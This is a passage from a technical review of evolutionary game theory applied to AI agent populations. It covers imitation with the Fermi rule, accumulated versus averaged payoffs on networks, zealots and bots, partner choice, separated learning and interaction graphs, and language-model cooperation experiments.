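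On the square lattice, the whole population ended up with the same K, even while cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. In one simulation by Szolnoki and colleagues with a million agents, b = 1.05 and five initial values of K, reaching a single K took about 1,000 updates per agent. The surviving value was slightly below the one that produces the most cooperation when everyone shares it. This is probably because agents in clusters of cooperators earn high payoffs, so their neighbours copy them, including the noise level that sustains such clusters.

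On the kagome lattice, which is made of connected triangles, the outcome depends on b and on the starting values of K. When b is above about 1.18, the lowest available K wins. At b = 1.1, the population moves towards K = 0 if all its values start below 0.038, and towards about 0.21 if they all start above that. If the starting values cover the whole range, it also moves towards about 0.21.

For AI agents, this would require K to be something one agent can copy from another. Instructions on how much weight to give payoff differences might qualify. An agent that copied a neighbour's entire prompt would get the strategy and the noise level together, whereas agents in the simulations copy them independently.

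Selection on K also requires cooperators and defectors to coexist. Once cooperators die out on the square lattice, everyone earns nothing, so each comparison leads to copying with probability one half and values of K spread only by chance. At a temptation of b = 1.1, just above the limit for cooperation, Szolnoki and colleagues restored selection by making agents change strategy at random with a probability of 2%. Selection then favoured a K of about 0.25. The language-model experiment on the square lattice used a temptation well above the limit, so copying alone would not have favoured any particular K there.

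## Unequal payoffs and unequal agents

The temperature K sets how strongly a payoff gap affects the probability of copying, so it has a clear meaning only if both agents' payoffs measure the same thing. They do in the standard model, where every agent has the same payoff matrix, all payoffs are on one scale, and a strategy that earned a neighbour a high payoff could earn the copier about as much. Populations of AI agents can break all of these assumptions. Some agents have far more partners than others, some give up more than others when they cooperate, and some never change their behaviour.

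### Hubs and two ways of counting payoffs

Suppose agents play the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 on a scale-free network. A cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, so it earns 25. One of its defecting neighbours has only two neighbours, both cooperators, and earns 3. With accumulated payoffs, the hub earns 22 more than the defector, so the defector copies it. With averaged payoffs, the hub earns 0.5 per game and the defector earns 1.5, so the hub copies the defector.

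In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco used accumulated payoffs and found that cooperators dominated scale-free networks for every b between 1 and 2. Under their rule, unlike the Fermi rule, an agent copies only a neighbour with a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. For the defector in the example, that probability is 29%.

Cooperating hubs do well because each neighbour that copies them and starts to cooperate adds 1 to their payoff. At b = 1.5, a defecting hub with 25 cooperating neighbours starts out earning 37.5, but it loses 1.5 each time one of them copies it, so it earns 3 by the time two cooperators are left. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows a run at the same b in which cooperation jumped after about 16,000 updates per agent, when the last defecting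 hub switched to cooperation and its neighbours followed.

Averaging payoffs removes most of this advantage. Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, used averaged payoffs on scale-free networks of 10,000 agents with four neighbours on average. Under the Fermi rule with K between 0.02 and 0.04, cooperators died out when b exceeded a threshold, which was lower for higher K. The results were broadly similar on a random graph where every agent had four neighbours.

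Szolnoki, Perc and Danku also studied mixtures of the two methods, in which an agent's payoff is α times its total plus (1 − α) times its average. As α fell from 1 to 0, cooperation declined steadily, and at α = 0 cooperators were practically extinct above b = 1.2. Strategies still spread mainly from hubs to small nodes until α reached 0, when the direction reversed. In the example, the hub's payoff is 0.5 + 24.5α and the defector's is 1.5 + 1.5α, so even a small weight on the total, anything above about 0.04, puts the hub ahead.

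Hubs help cooperation less when cooperators are rare and give up some payoff for each partner. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) started with 5,000 defectors and let random strategy switches introduce cooperators. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, accumulated payoffs again led to much more cooperation than averaged ones. The difference shrank as the average number of neighbours rose from 4 to 16, because cooperation fell under accumulation and rose under averaging.

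They then repeated the simulations with a donation game in which the cost of cooperating was b − 1, and cooperation survived only near b = 1.1. At b = 1.5, a cooperating hub with five cooperating and 45 defecting neighbours earns 5 − 45 × 0.5 = −17.5 in this game. The same hub would earn 5 in the weak prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator gets 0 from each defecting neighbour. At b = 1.1, it earns 5 − 45 × 0.1 = 0.5 in the donation game.

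### Where zero lies

Accumulated payoffs have another weakness on networks with hubs. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, proved that adding the same constant to every payoff in the matrix can change who copies whom. An agent with 50 neighbours receives the constant 50 times and an agent with two receives it twice, even though it doesn't change either agent's incentive to cooperate or defect.

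Suppose every game now costs each player a fee of 0.5, whatever the player does:

| Payoffs in the example | Cooperating hub | Defector with two neighbours | Who tends to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated, no fee | 25 | 3 | The defector |
| Accumulated, with fee | 0 | 2 | The hub |
| Averaged, no fee | 0.5 | 1.5 | The hub |
| Averaged, with fee | 0 | 1 | The hub |

The fee leaves the gap in averaged payoffs at 1 but reverses the gap in accumulated payoffs, as would any fee above about 0.46. Luthi and colleagues propose a third method, which subtracts from each payoff the minimum a player can guarantee itself in a single game, then sums the differences. The fee lowers both the payoff and that minimum by 0.5, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

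Fees of this kind are realistic for AI agents, because somebody pays for the computing time each exchange uses. Payoffs stated as penalties, as in Han and colleagues' interrogation games, would have a similar effect on a network. An agent with many partners would usually have the worst total payoff, however well it played.

Whether total or average payoffs suit a model of AI agents depends on what the copier sees and cares about. An operator who compares the profits of trading agents sees totals, net of running costs. A user who asks whether a friend's assistant is any good hears something closer to an average over tasks. Averaging may also suit an agent with fixed computing power, because the more partners it has, the less computation it can devote to each. Luthi and colleagues make the same point about people with many contacts.

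The copier can average another agent's payoff only if it knows how many partners that agent has. An experimenter could show a language model a neighbour's total payoff and number of partners, then vary one at a time to see what the model responds to. Without such a test, the finding that GPT-4o agents cooperated most on scale-free networks is weak evidence that hubs spread cooperation in the way Santos and Pacheco described.

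On a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the choice between summing and averaging an agent's payoffs changes only the scale of K. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) notes that under weak selection the two methods also agree for group games on such networks.

### Different games at different nodes

Agents with the same number of partners may still face different costs and benefits. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, gave each location on a network its own payoffs. They proved that, under weak selection on a large regular network, the population behaves approximately as if everyone played one game whose payoffs are the averages over all linked pairs. The result covers four update rules, including pairwise comparison with fitness equal to exp(β × payoff), which is the Fermi rule.

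For donation games, this average game is also a donation game, with the average benefit and the average cost. It doesn't matter which agents have the low costs or where they are in the network. Under weak selection, the Fermi rule never favours cooperation in a donation game on a regular network, so lowering the cost of cooperation for some agents doesn't make the rule favour it.

Averaging the payoffs can also produce a different kind of game from the one some agents are playing. In one of McAvoy and Hauert's snowdrift games, a cleared road is worth 5 to every agent, but the cost of clearing it is about 2.6 for half of them and about 5.4 for the other half. The high-cost agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the cost of clearing the road alone exceeds the benefit. Under weak selection, the whole population still behaves as if everyone were playing a snowdrift game with the average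 cost of 4.

This example assumes that two cooperators each clear half the snow. If the agent with the higher cost instead clears less, so that both bear an equal burden, the arrangement of agents affects the average payoff for mutual cooperation. Let the benefit be 4 and the two costs 0.5 and 5.5. Two high-cost cooperators then get 1.25 each, while a mixed pair gets about 3.54 each. The average is therefore higher in a network that mostly links high-cost agents to low-cost ones.

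The theorem depends on weak selection because the Fermi curve is almost straight for small payoff gaps and bends for large ones. Suppose a neighbour is 4 ahead at one location and 2 behind at another, which averages to 1 ahead:

| β | Average of the two copying probabilities | Copying probability at the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.5025 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

In McAvoy and Hauert's simulations of the snowdrift game with death-birth updating, the results already differed from the approximation's predictions at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the mixed population's rate of change was no longer the average of the rates for the two separate games. An experimenter studying agents that respond strongly to payoffs therefore cannot replace their different games with a single average game.

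### Payoffs that change with play

Agents can also change the game they are in. For instance, two AI agents that have worked well together might receive larger joint tasks, then lose them after one cheats. Zhang and colleagues model this with two donation games. If both partners cooperate, their next game has the higher benefit b₁; otherwise, it has the lower benefit b₂.

On a ring of Fermi agents, the benefits to the last cooperator and the first defector then no longer cancel. The cooperator receives b₁ from the cooperator on its other side, while the defector receives only b₂ because it and the last cooperator play the worse game. The cooperator has the higher payoff if b₁ − b₂ is more than 2c.

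Zhang and colleagues cite the same condition for large regular networks under weak selection. The condition assumes the population is also large compared with b₂. In a population of 100 with b₂ = 100, they found the required difference was about 4c.

Changing games do not always help cooperation. In the snowdrift game, Zhang and colleagues found that the same mechanism raised the benefit needed for a single cooperator to take over the population more often than by chance. A cooperator who shovels alone moves to the less valuable game, so it gets less for its work. On regular networks with death-birth updating, however, changing games had no effect on whether cooperation was more likely to take over than defection.

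### Luck as temperature

Random variation in payoffs can act like a higher temperature, as it does when agents judge each other by only a few games. Traulsen and colleagues had already suggested this in their 2006 paper on pairwise comparison, but expected the approximation to improve as the spread of payoffs narrowed.

When K = 1 and a neighbour is ahead by 0.6 half the time and 1.6 the other half, the overall probability of copying is 0.739, compared with 0.750 if the gap were always at its average of 1.1. A Fermi agent facing that constant gap would need a K of about 1.06 to copy with probability 0.739, so in this example luck has the same effect as a slightly higher temperature.

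If the neighbour is usually 1 behind but is 20 ahead one time in ten, the average lead is again 1.1, but the overall probability of copying is only 0.34. Applying the Fermi rule to the average lead cannot give 0.34 for any value of K, because the rule gives a copying probability above one half whenever the neighbour is ahead. Agents whose income comes from rare large wins, such as finding a valuable software bug, could have payoffs like these.

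The variation in payoffs must also be redrawn for each comparison. An agent that permanently has a better location or richer clients will look successful in every comparison, and others will keep copying its strategy even though the strategy had little to do with its success. This biases copying toward that agent's strategy, whereas a higher temperature would make copying more random. Shocks that raise or lower both agents' payoffs by the same amount have no effect on copying, because the difference between the payoffs stays the same.

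### Copying a strategy without the ability behind it

In biological models, an offspring can inherit its parent's strength along with its strategy, whereas an imitator copies only the strategy. McAvoy and Hauert show that this difference separates models of imitation from models of reproduction, although it has no visible effect when all individuals are alike. When agents imitate, their abilities stay at their nodes, so the result for different games at different nodes applies. If agents are replaced instead, ability and strategy spread together.

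Strategies spread through AI populations by both imitation and replacement. Copying a successful agent's prompt to a weaker model transfers only the strategy, while replacing the weaker agent with a clone of the successful one transfers the model too. Language models given the same game differ widely in how much they cooperate, so the same prompt may produce different actions in different models.

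Under the Fermi rule, a strong and a weak agent in the same position are equally likely to copy a cooperator, even though copying lowers the weak agent's payoff more. For example, in a network where each cooperator helps its four neighbours check their work, each act of help might add 3 to the receiver's payoff and subtract 1 from the helper's if the helper is a strong model, or 4 if it is weak. A strong cooperator with three cooperating neighbours then has a payoff of 9 − 4 = 5. A weak defector next to it, with no other cooperating neighbour, has a payoff of 3. At K = 1, the weak agent copies the strong one with probability 0.88. If it does, its payoff falls to 3 − 16 = −13, whereas a strong agent's would fall to 3 − 4 = −1.

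Payoff comparisons can also mislead agents that act for different principals (people or firms). If one agent's payoff is money saved and another's is customer satisfaction, the difference between their payoffs depends on the units. Willis and colleagues avoided this by rescaling all payoffs to between 0 and 1, but that is an assumption about how users compare their experiences. Even shared units don't help when the principals' goals conflict. A seller's agent may earn a great deal by holding out for a high price, but a buyer's agent that copied it would lose money for its principal.

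A sensible simulation would let agents copy only those with the same role and similar abilities, or let them learn from their own payoffs. Researchers can also measure the problem by running each strategy on every type of agent and comparing the payoffs. If the strategies rank differently for different types, no single payoff gap is a reliable guide to what every type should copy.

### Cooperators that never switch

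Some agents do not revise their strategies, perhaps because their developer has fixed their instructions. Physicists call them zealots. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, added y permanent cooperators for every ordinary player in a large, well-mixed population playing the weak prisoner's dilemma. With an update rule based on the Moran process and a selection strength w, all ordinary players end up cooperating if

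T ≤ 1 + y/w

With five zealots per 100 ordinary players, this allows a temptation T of up to 1.5 at w = 0.1 but only 1.05 at w = 1. Masuda's simulations with the pairwise comparison rule gave qualitatively the same results.

A similar condition for the Fermi rule follows from the situation just before full cooperation. A remaining defector can copy ordinary cooperators or zealots, while only the ordinary cooperators can copy it back. Zealots therefore increase switches to cooperation by a factor of 1 + y. If agents use averaged payoffs, the higher payoff from defection makes each switch to defection exp[(T − 1)/K] times as likely as the reverse. Cooperation continues to grow if the first factor is larger, which means

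T < 1 + K ln(1 + y)

Noise helps the zealots here because it leads ordinary players to copy them despite their lower payoffs, but the benefit is small at realistic noise levels. Traulsen and colleagues fitted K to students' choices in an experiment where the temptation was 1.33 times the reward. With that K, converted to averaged payoffs, the same temptation would require roughly 60 zealots per 100 ordinary players.

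### Bots that affect payoffs without being copied

In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) asked how many programmed agents, or bots, would best promote cooperation in a human network. In their main model, ordinary individuals never copy the bots, so the bots affect them only by changing their payoffs. Neutral bots give everyone a payoff of zero. Tit-for-tat bots give cooperators the payoff for mutual cooperation and defectors the payoff for mutual defection.

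The simulated network had 800 nodes with four neighbours each, and b/c was 3.5. Ordinary individuals followed death-birth updating with β = 0.002. Under this rule, selection opposes cooperation when there are no bots, because b/c is below the number of neighbours. According to the paper's formulas, cooperation rises above one half once neutral bots occupy about 17% of the nodes or tit-for-tat bots about 5%. It peaks when bots occupy between 40% and 50%. At 45%, the formulas give about 56% cooperation with neutral bots and 78% with tit-for-tat bots, compared with 42% without bots.

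Neutral bots help cooperation because they replace ordinary neighbours. Rearranging the threshold shows that a share p of bots lowers the required b/c from k to k − p(k − 1). If there are too many bots, ordinary individuals have few ordinary neighbours to play with or copy, and the level of cooperation moves back towards one half.

These thresholds do not apply under the Fermi rule. When a defector is compared with a cooperating neighbour, the defector still benefits from that neighbour's cooperation, so diluting the network with neutral bots would help cooperation much less. Tit-for-tat bots would still reward cooperators directly. If the benefits from ordinary neighbours roughly cancel, as they do without bots, the cooperator has the higher payoff only when tit-for-tat bots occupy about 38% of the nodes, instead of 5%.

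Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models controlled the bots and followed generous, harsh or unconditionally cooperative policies. They again found a threshold and an optimum. The ordinary individuals were still simulated imitators, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may update their strategies differently.

### Truth-tellers that encourage deception

Zealots can also have the opposite of the intended effect under the Fermi rule. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) simulates 900 agents that can deceive others, tell the truth, or tell the truth and give up some payoff to investigate others' claims. With the main settings, the payoffs form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. A deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator, and an investigator gains 0.15 from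 a deceiver. The other player loses the same amount each time.

Agents added up their payoffs and copied each other by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. The researchers made a random share of the agents permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators, whom the others could copy. The table shows which share of permanent agents had the strongest effect, and how many of the remaining agents deceived or told the truth at that share. For the scale-free network, it gives the strongest effect at low shares.

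| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Fixed investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | about 70% | 20% | about 80% |

Fixed truth-tellers give deceivers a permanent supply of victims. Song and colleagues argue that investigators succeed because they challenge deceivers, but the payoff cycle suggests that a permanent supply of investigators also promotes truth-telling directly, since truth-tellers gain even more from investigators than investigators gain from deceivers.

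That gain arises because the model defines an agent's payoff as its advantage over its partner. A truth-teller paired with an investigator scores 0.25 only because the investigator spent resources on a check and the truth-teller did not. If payoffs measured what each agent actually received, truth-tellers would no longer have this reason to do well beside investigators. The finding about investigators therefore depends on agents caring about relative success, which an AI system working for its own user may not do.

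The comparison between networks also mixes the pattern of links with the amount of noise relative to payoffs. Agents add up their payoffs from all their partners, of whom there are four on the lattice and 899 in the fully connected population. The same average advantage per partner therefore gives a total advantage about 225 times larger in the fully connected population, while K stays at 0.1. Averaging the payoffs, or increasing K in proportion to the number of partners, would show how much of the difference comes from the links themselves.

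## Networks that change and copying beyond one's partners

Under the Fermi rule, cooperators on a lattice survive in clusters, which take time to form. A defector that copies a cooperating neighbour joins its cluster, but benefits only if those cooperators remain its neighbours in later rounds. If links changed at random after every round, its next partners would be a random sample of the population, and cooperation would decline as it does in a well-mixed population. The phase diagrams for lattices therefore apply only where links last long enough for copying to build clusters.

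Many AI agents could change partners faster than that. An agent that hires other agents for small jobs might pick a new one every hour, while its operator rewrites its prompt once a month.

### When links change faster than strategies

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, worked out what happens when links change much faster than strategies. In their model, which they call active linking, each kind of link forms at one rate and breaks at another. At any moment, the share of possible links that exist is

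φ = formation rate / (formation rate + breaking rate)

For example, suppose all links form at a rate of 0.3 and break at a rate of 0.033 between two cooperators and 0.7 otherwise. Then 90% of the possible links between cooperators exist at any time, but 30% of the others. Links form and break many times between two strategy updates, so an agent's total payoff depends only on these shares. The population behaves like a well-mixed one playing a game with each payoff multiplied by the corresponding share, φ.

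The table applies these shares to the prisoner's dilemma that Traulsen and colleagues used for their population of 20:

| Outcome for the agent | Payoff | Share of links (φ) | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Only the agent cooperates (S) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only the agent defects (T) | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Both defect (P) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weighted payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2.4x + 0.3 and a defector earns 0.6x + 0.6, so cooperators earn more once x is above one sixth. With ten cooperators in the population of 20 and β = 0.1, active linking raises the chance that cooperators take over from less than one in a billion to 99%. It does more to protect cooperation than to start it, since a single cooperator takes over only about 4% of the time, slightly less than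 the 5% expected by chance.

Cooperators do well here because they have more links, so the result depends on how agents count payoffs. If agents compared average payoffs per link, defectors would be ahead at every x. If they compared totals, but a fee of 2 were subtracted from each side's payoff in every exchange, cooperators would need to make up half the population instead of a sixth. At a fee of 2.5, defectors would lead in every mixture, although mutual cooperation would still be worth 0.5 to each partner.

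Pacheco and colleagues also simulated 100 agents at intermediate linking speeds. The results were close to the predictions for either very fast or very slow linking, except when the ratio of linking speed to imitation speed fell within about a tenfold range.

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, combined the Fermi rule with agents that can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. The strength of the link between two agents quickly adjusts to the average of their degrees of cooperation, x and y. In a donation game, the more cooperative of the two then earns more if

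(b − c)m > c(x + y)

where m is the population's average degree of cooperation. For two agents close to the average, x + y is about 2m and the condition becomes b > 3c. In the simulations, the changing network produced much more cooperation than a fixed, fully connected one when b was above 3c, and about the same amount below it. On the fully connected network, the size of b made no difference because everyone received the same benefit.

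### How quickly agents must drop defectors

Pacheco and colleagues chose the link rates themselves. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, let agents compete over links. They simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each, playing a donation game with b/c = 2. The ratio W is the number of link updates per strategy update:

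1. With probability 1/(1 + W), the program carries out an ordinary Fermi update of one agent's strategy.
2. Otherwise, it considers a link. If both agents cooperate, the link stays.
3. If one agent cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to keep the link. The Fermi formula decides who gets its way, with the higher earner more likely to win.
4. If the cooperator wins, it keeps its end of the link and moves the other end from the defector to one of the defector's neighbours, chosen at random.

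When two defectors share a link, both want to move it, and the same formula decides which of them does.

Each time a cooperator moves a link, the defector loses a partner, while the cooperator still has the same number of partners. Without link updates, the outcome matched that of a well-mixed population. When W was above about 4, meaning that at least four in five updates concerned links, cooperators eliminated the defectors. The critical W rose with the number of neighbours, because agents had more links to move.

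The simulation used β = 0.005, so payoffs had little influence. If half of an agent's 30 neighbours cooperate, it earns 0 as a cooperator and 30 as a defector, but a cooperator earning 0 copies a defector earning 30 with a probability of only 54%. The cooperator also wins 46% of disputes over their link. Whether an agent wants to leave depends only on what its partner does, not on β, so cooperators lose some disputes but nobody tries to leave them. At higher β, cooperators lose more disputes, and Santos and colleagues found that the critical W rises.

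If agents differ in how quickly they change partners, selection can act on that speed too. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) report in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* that competition between cooperators and defectors leads to an arms race in how fast they adjust their links.

W could be high for agents that choose a contractor for each task, and close to zero for agents that a company has assigned to a fixed workflow. The model also assumes that an agent can tell when its partner defects, which is hard if the partner's work is difficult to check.

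### People who choose their partners

Experiments with people support the idea that the speed at which links change matters. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation declined when links stayed fixed, when the researchers shuffled them every round, and when players could change them only occasionally. It stayed high when players could change their links often. Players tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators.

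Cooperation in changing networks may not spread by copying. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* that when links could change, selfishness was contagious but cooperation was not. People switched to cooperation regardless of what their neighbours were doing, possibly to attract new partners. A Fermi agent surrounded by defectors cannot make that switch, because it has no cooperator to copy.

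*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) reports that 1,529 people in 90 networks cooperated most when links could change at an intermediate rate, a "Goldilocks" effect. When links could change only slowly, people kept many of them, even to defectors. In the model of Santos and colleagues, by contrast, cooperators kept winning when W rose above its critical value.

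### Language models that choose their partners

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, gave language models a similar choice. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. In each round, an agent could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour $0.10, or keep its money. The program then showed it either a neighbour, which it could keep or drop, or an unlinked agent, which it could add or skip. Agents knew their own budget and what their neighbours had done in the previous round, but were not told what their neighbours had earned, so they had no direct way to copy the better-paid ones.

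The agents ran on four small open models that are now well behind the best ones. In some runs all eight agents used the same model, and in others each model controlled two agents. The table gives cooperation rates for the single-model runs by initial network type.

| Model | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
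| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

In the mixed groups, overall cooperation was 66% on the small-world network, 70% on the scale-free one and 76% on the random one. Fardnia and colleagues think that random links helped by letting agents interact more broadly. But these agents also started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free one and 2.5 on the random one. Cooperation was higher where agents started with fewer neighbours, which could explain the result equally well.

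The mixed groups did not exclude their defectors. The average number of neighbours grew on all three networks. On the small-world network it reached 6.5 out of a possible seven, even though the Phi-3 agents there cooperated only 28% of the time. Links followed behaviour more closely in the single-model runs, where groups of Mistral or Llama 3 agents tended to gain links and groups of Gemma 3 agents lost them.

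Instructions also had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when told to maximise their own. The selfish instruction may have made agents worry about losing partners, but it may also have changed their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the network.

A fixed-network control would help separate these explanations, but Fardnia and colleagues did not include one. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used random rewiring, which tests whether lasting links matter but not whether choosing them does. A better control would replay the link changes from an earlier run, so the network would change in the same way but the agents' choices would not affect it. If the agents knew this and cooperated less, the difference would show how much partner choice had encouraged cooperation.

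Other language-model experiments connect partner choice to reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents gossip, update each other's reputation scores and use the scores to decide which links to keep. RepuNet relies on researchers adding altruistic agents, so its results do not show that self-interested agents would start cooperating without them.

Partner choice can also make cooperation the better strategy for agents that learn only from their own rewards. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which a learner keeps its partner only if both cooperated and otherwise draws a new one at random. Suppose half the population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and they play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A learner that always cooperates has a 50%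 chance of a cooperating partner in the first round, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third, because it keeps every cooperator it finds. A learner that always defects draws a new partner every round, so its chance stays at 50%. Over ten rounds, the cooperator earns 17 on average and the defector 15.

### Copying from agents one never plays

In the models so far, agents copy the neighbours they play with. But an AI agent could work with a few local partners while its operator takes a prompt from a public library, a leaderboard or a company in another industry. The interaction graph (who plays with whom) then differs from the learning graph (who can copy whom).

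Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave each agent h partners and g role models, with l agents being both. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, a donation game favours cooperation if

b/c > hg/l

When an agent's four partners are also its only role models, selection favours cooperation under the familiar condition b/c > 4. If only two of the four role models are also partners, the threshold rises to 8, and if only one is, it rises to 16. If none are, selection never favours cooperation. If an agent has four partners but can copy any of 1,000 agents, including those four, the threshold is 1,000.

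Copying makes agents resemble their role models. A cooperator's role models are therefore more likely than average to cooperate, but a partner who is not also a role model cooperates no more often than the rest of the population. Clusters on the learning graph thus benefit cooperators only where the learning graph overlaps with the interaction graph. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, in *Evolutionary graph theory*, showed that for three update rules the population becomes essentially well mixed when the overlap is small compared with the number of partners or role models.

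Of these three rules, birth-death updating is the closest to the Fermi rule, since agents compete with their direct neighbours in both. Under birth-death updating, weak selection never favours cooperation, however much the two graphs overlap, and the same kind of calculation gives this result for the Fermi rule. Separating the graphs therefore cannot make weak selection favour cooperation, but it can break up the clusters that sustain cooperation when payoffs matter more.

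For instance, suppose cooperators fill the lower half of a large square lattice and play the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.05 against defectors in the upper half. If agents copy only their neighbours, a defector can switch to cooperation only at the boundary between the two groups, where it has at least one cooperating neighbour. If agents can copy anyone, a defector deep in the upper half may switch to cooperation and earn nothing. A cooperator deep in the lower half may also switch to defection, and with four cooperating neighbours it then earns 4.2, more than any cooperator can.

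A leaderboard makes this worse. At first, cooperators deep in the lower half hold the top places with payoffs of 4, so agents that copy the leader become cooperators. But a single defector among them earns 4.2 and takes first place, and everyone who consults the leaderboard then sees defection as the best strategy. Most of them cannot earn 4.2 by defecting, because they lack four cooperating neighbours to exploit.

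*Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* describes simulations in which agents played only with direct neighbours but could learn from agents farther away. In public goods games with death-birth or imitation updating, cooperation fell as the learning distance grew, but at larger distances it recovered or stopped falling.

In *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, Pereda and Muller (2026) instead separated monitoring from play. Their 1,000 agents played on one network and copied each other there using the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. On a second network, vigilant agents reduced what a defector could gain from exploiting the cooperators they watched. One setting used random networks averaging four links per agent, b = 2 and monitoring that reached four steps. In that setting, about 73% of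 agents cooperated when the two networks were identical and almost none did when they were independent.

Copying and play always used the same links, so this does not test the learning graph. It does suggest that monitoring among AI agents may do little for cooperation if the agents they watch are not the ones they work with. Separating the two layers had little effect on scale-free networks, partly because the method used to generate these networks tended to make the same agents hubs in both layers.

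### When thousands of agents change at once

A provider can replace the language model behind thousands of agents overnight. This breaks two assumptions of the Fermi rule, because the agents change together and without comparing payoffs.

An update can also change agents that copying could never change, such as cooperators whose neighbours all cooperate. Suppose an update turns a random 30% of the agents in a large cluster of cooperators into defectors. On a square lattice, the remaining cooperators and the new defectors then both have 2.8 cooperating neighbours on average. The defectors earn b times as much, and the cooperators have lost the advantage of being in a cluster.

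The changes are also no longer independent. For 10,000 agents that switch independently in a well-mixed population, the random part of the change in cooperation, √(x(1 − x)/N), is 0.5 percentage points at x = 0.5. If they switch in ten equal blocks, only ten decisions are independent, and the random part grows to about 16 points, the same as in a population of ten agents. A researcher who fits K to logs should therefore treat a provider's update as a single event, because counting it as thousands of separate decisions would make the estimate look far too precise.

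A provider that chose its agents' strategy to maximise their average payoff could gain from cooperation even in a game where no agent would gain by cooperating alone. Suppose a provider runs 40% of the agents in a large, well-mixed population that plays a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. An agent that starts cooperating alone loses 1. If all the provider's agents start cooperating, each loses 1 but gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from the others, so their average payoff rises by 0.2. The provider would miss this gain if it used the Fermi rule to compare itself with a rival whose agents defect, because the rival's agents receive the same 1.2 without giving anything up and so earn 1 more.

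Agents can also change at the same time without a provider. Experiments with language models usually run in rounds, and many simulations use synchronous updating, in which all agents revise their strategies at once based on the previous round. Pereda and Muller used synchronous updating, then repeated eight of their settings with one agent changing at a time. Extending the reach of monitoring still increased cooperation in all eight, and the increase differed by only about 4 percentage points on average.

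Synchronous updating can matter much more in a snowdrift game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a large, well-mixed population of Fermi agents that revise one at a time settles at one third cooperators. If they all revise at once at a temperature near zero, the share of cooperators overshoots that level. When the share starts at 20%, cooperators have the higher payoff, so every defector that compares itself with a cooperator copies it, and the share jumps to 36%. Defectors then have the higher payoff, and the share falls to 13%. It then rises to 24% and 43% before falling again to 18%.

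More noise stops these swings. If agents compare average payoffs per game, a population near the balance point returns to it when the noise K is above about 0.17. Below that, cooperation keeps swinging if all agents update at once, but settles if they update one at a time. Repeated swings in an experiment run in rounds may therefore come from the timing of updates. Letting a random tenth of the agents update in each round would test this without changing the game or the prompts.
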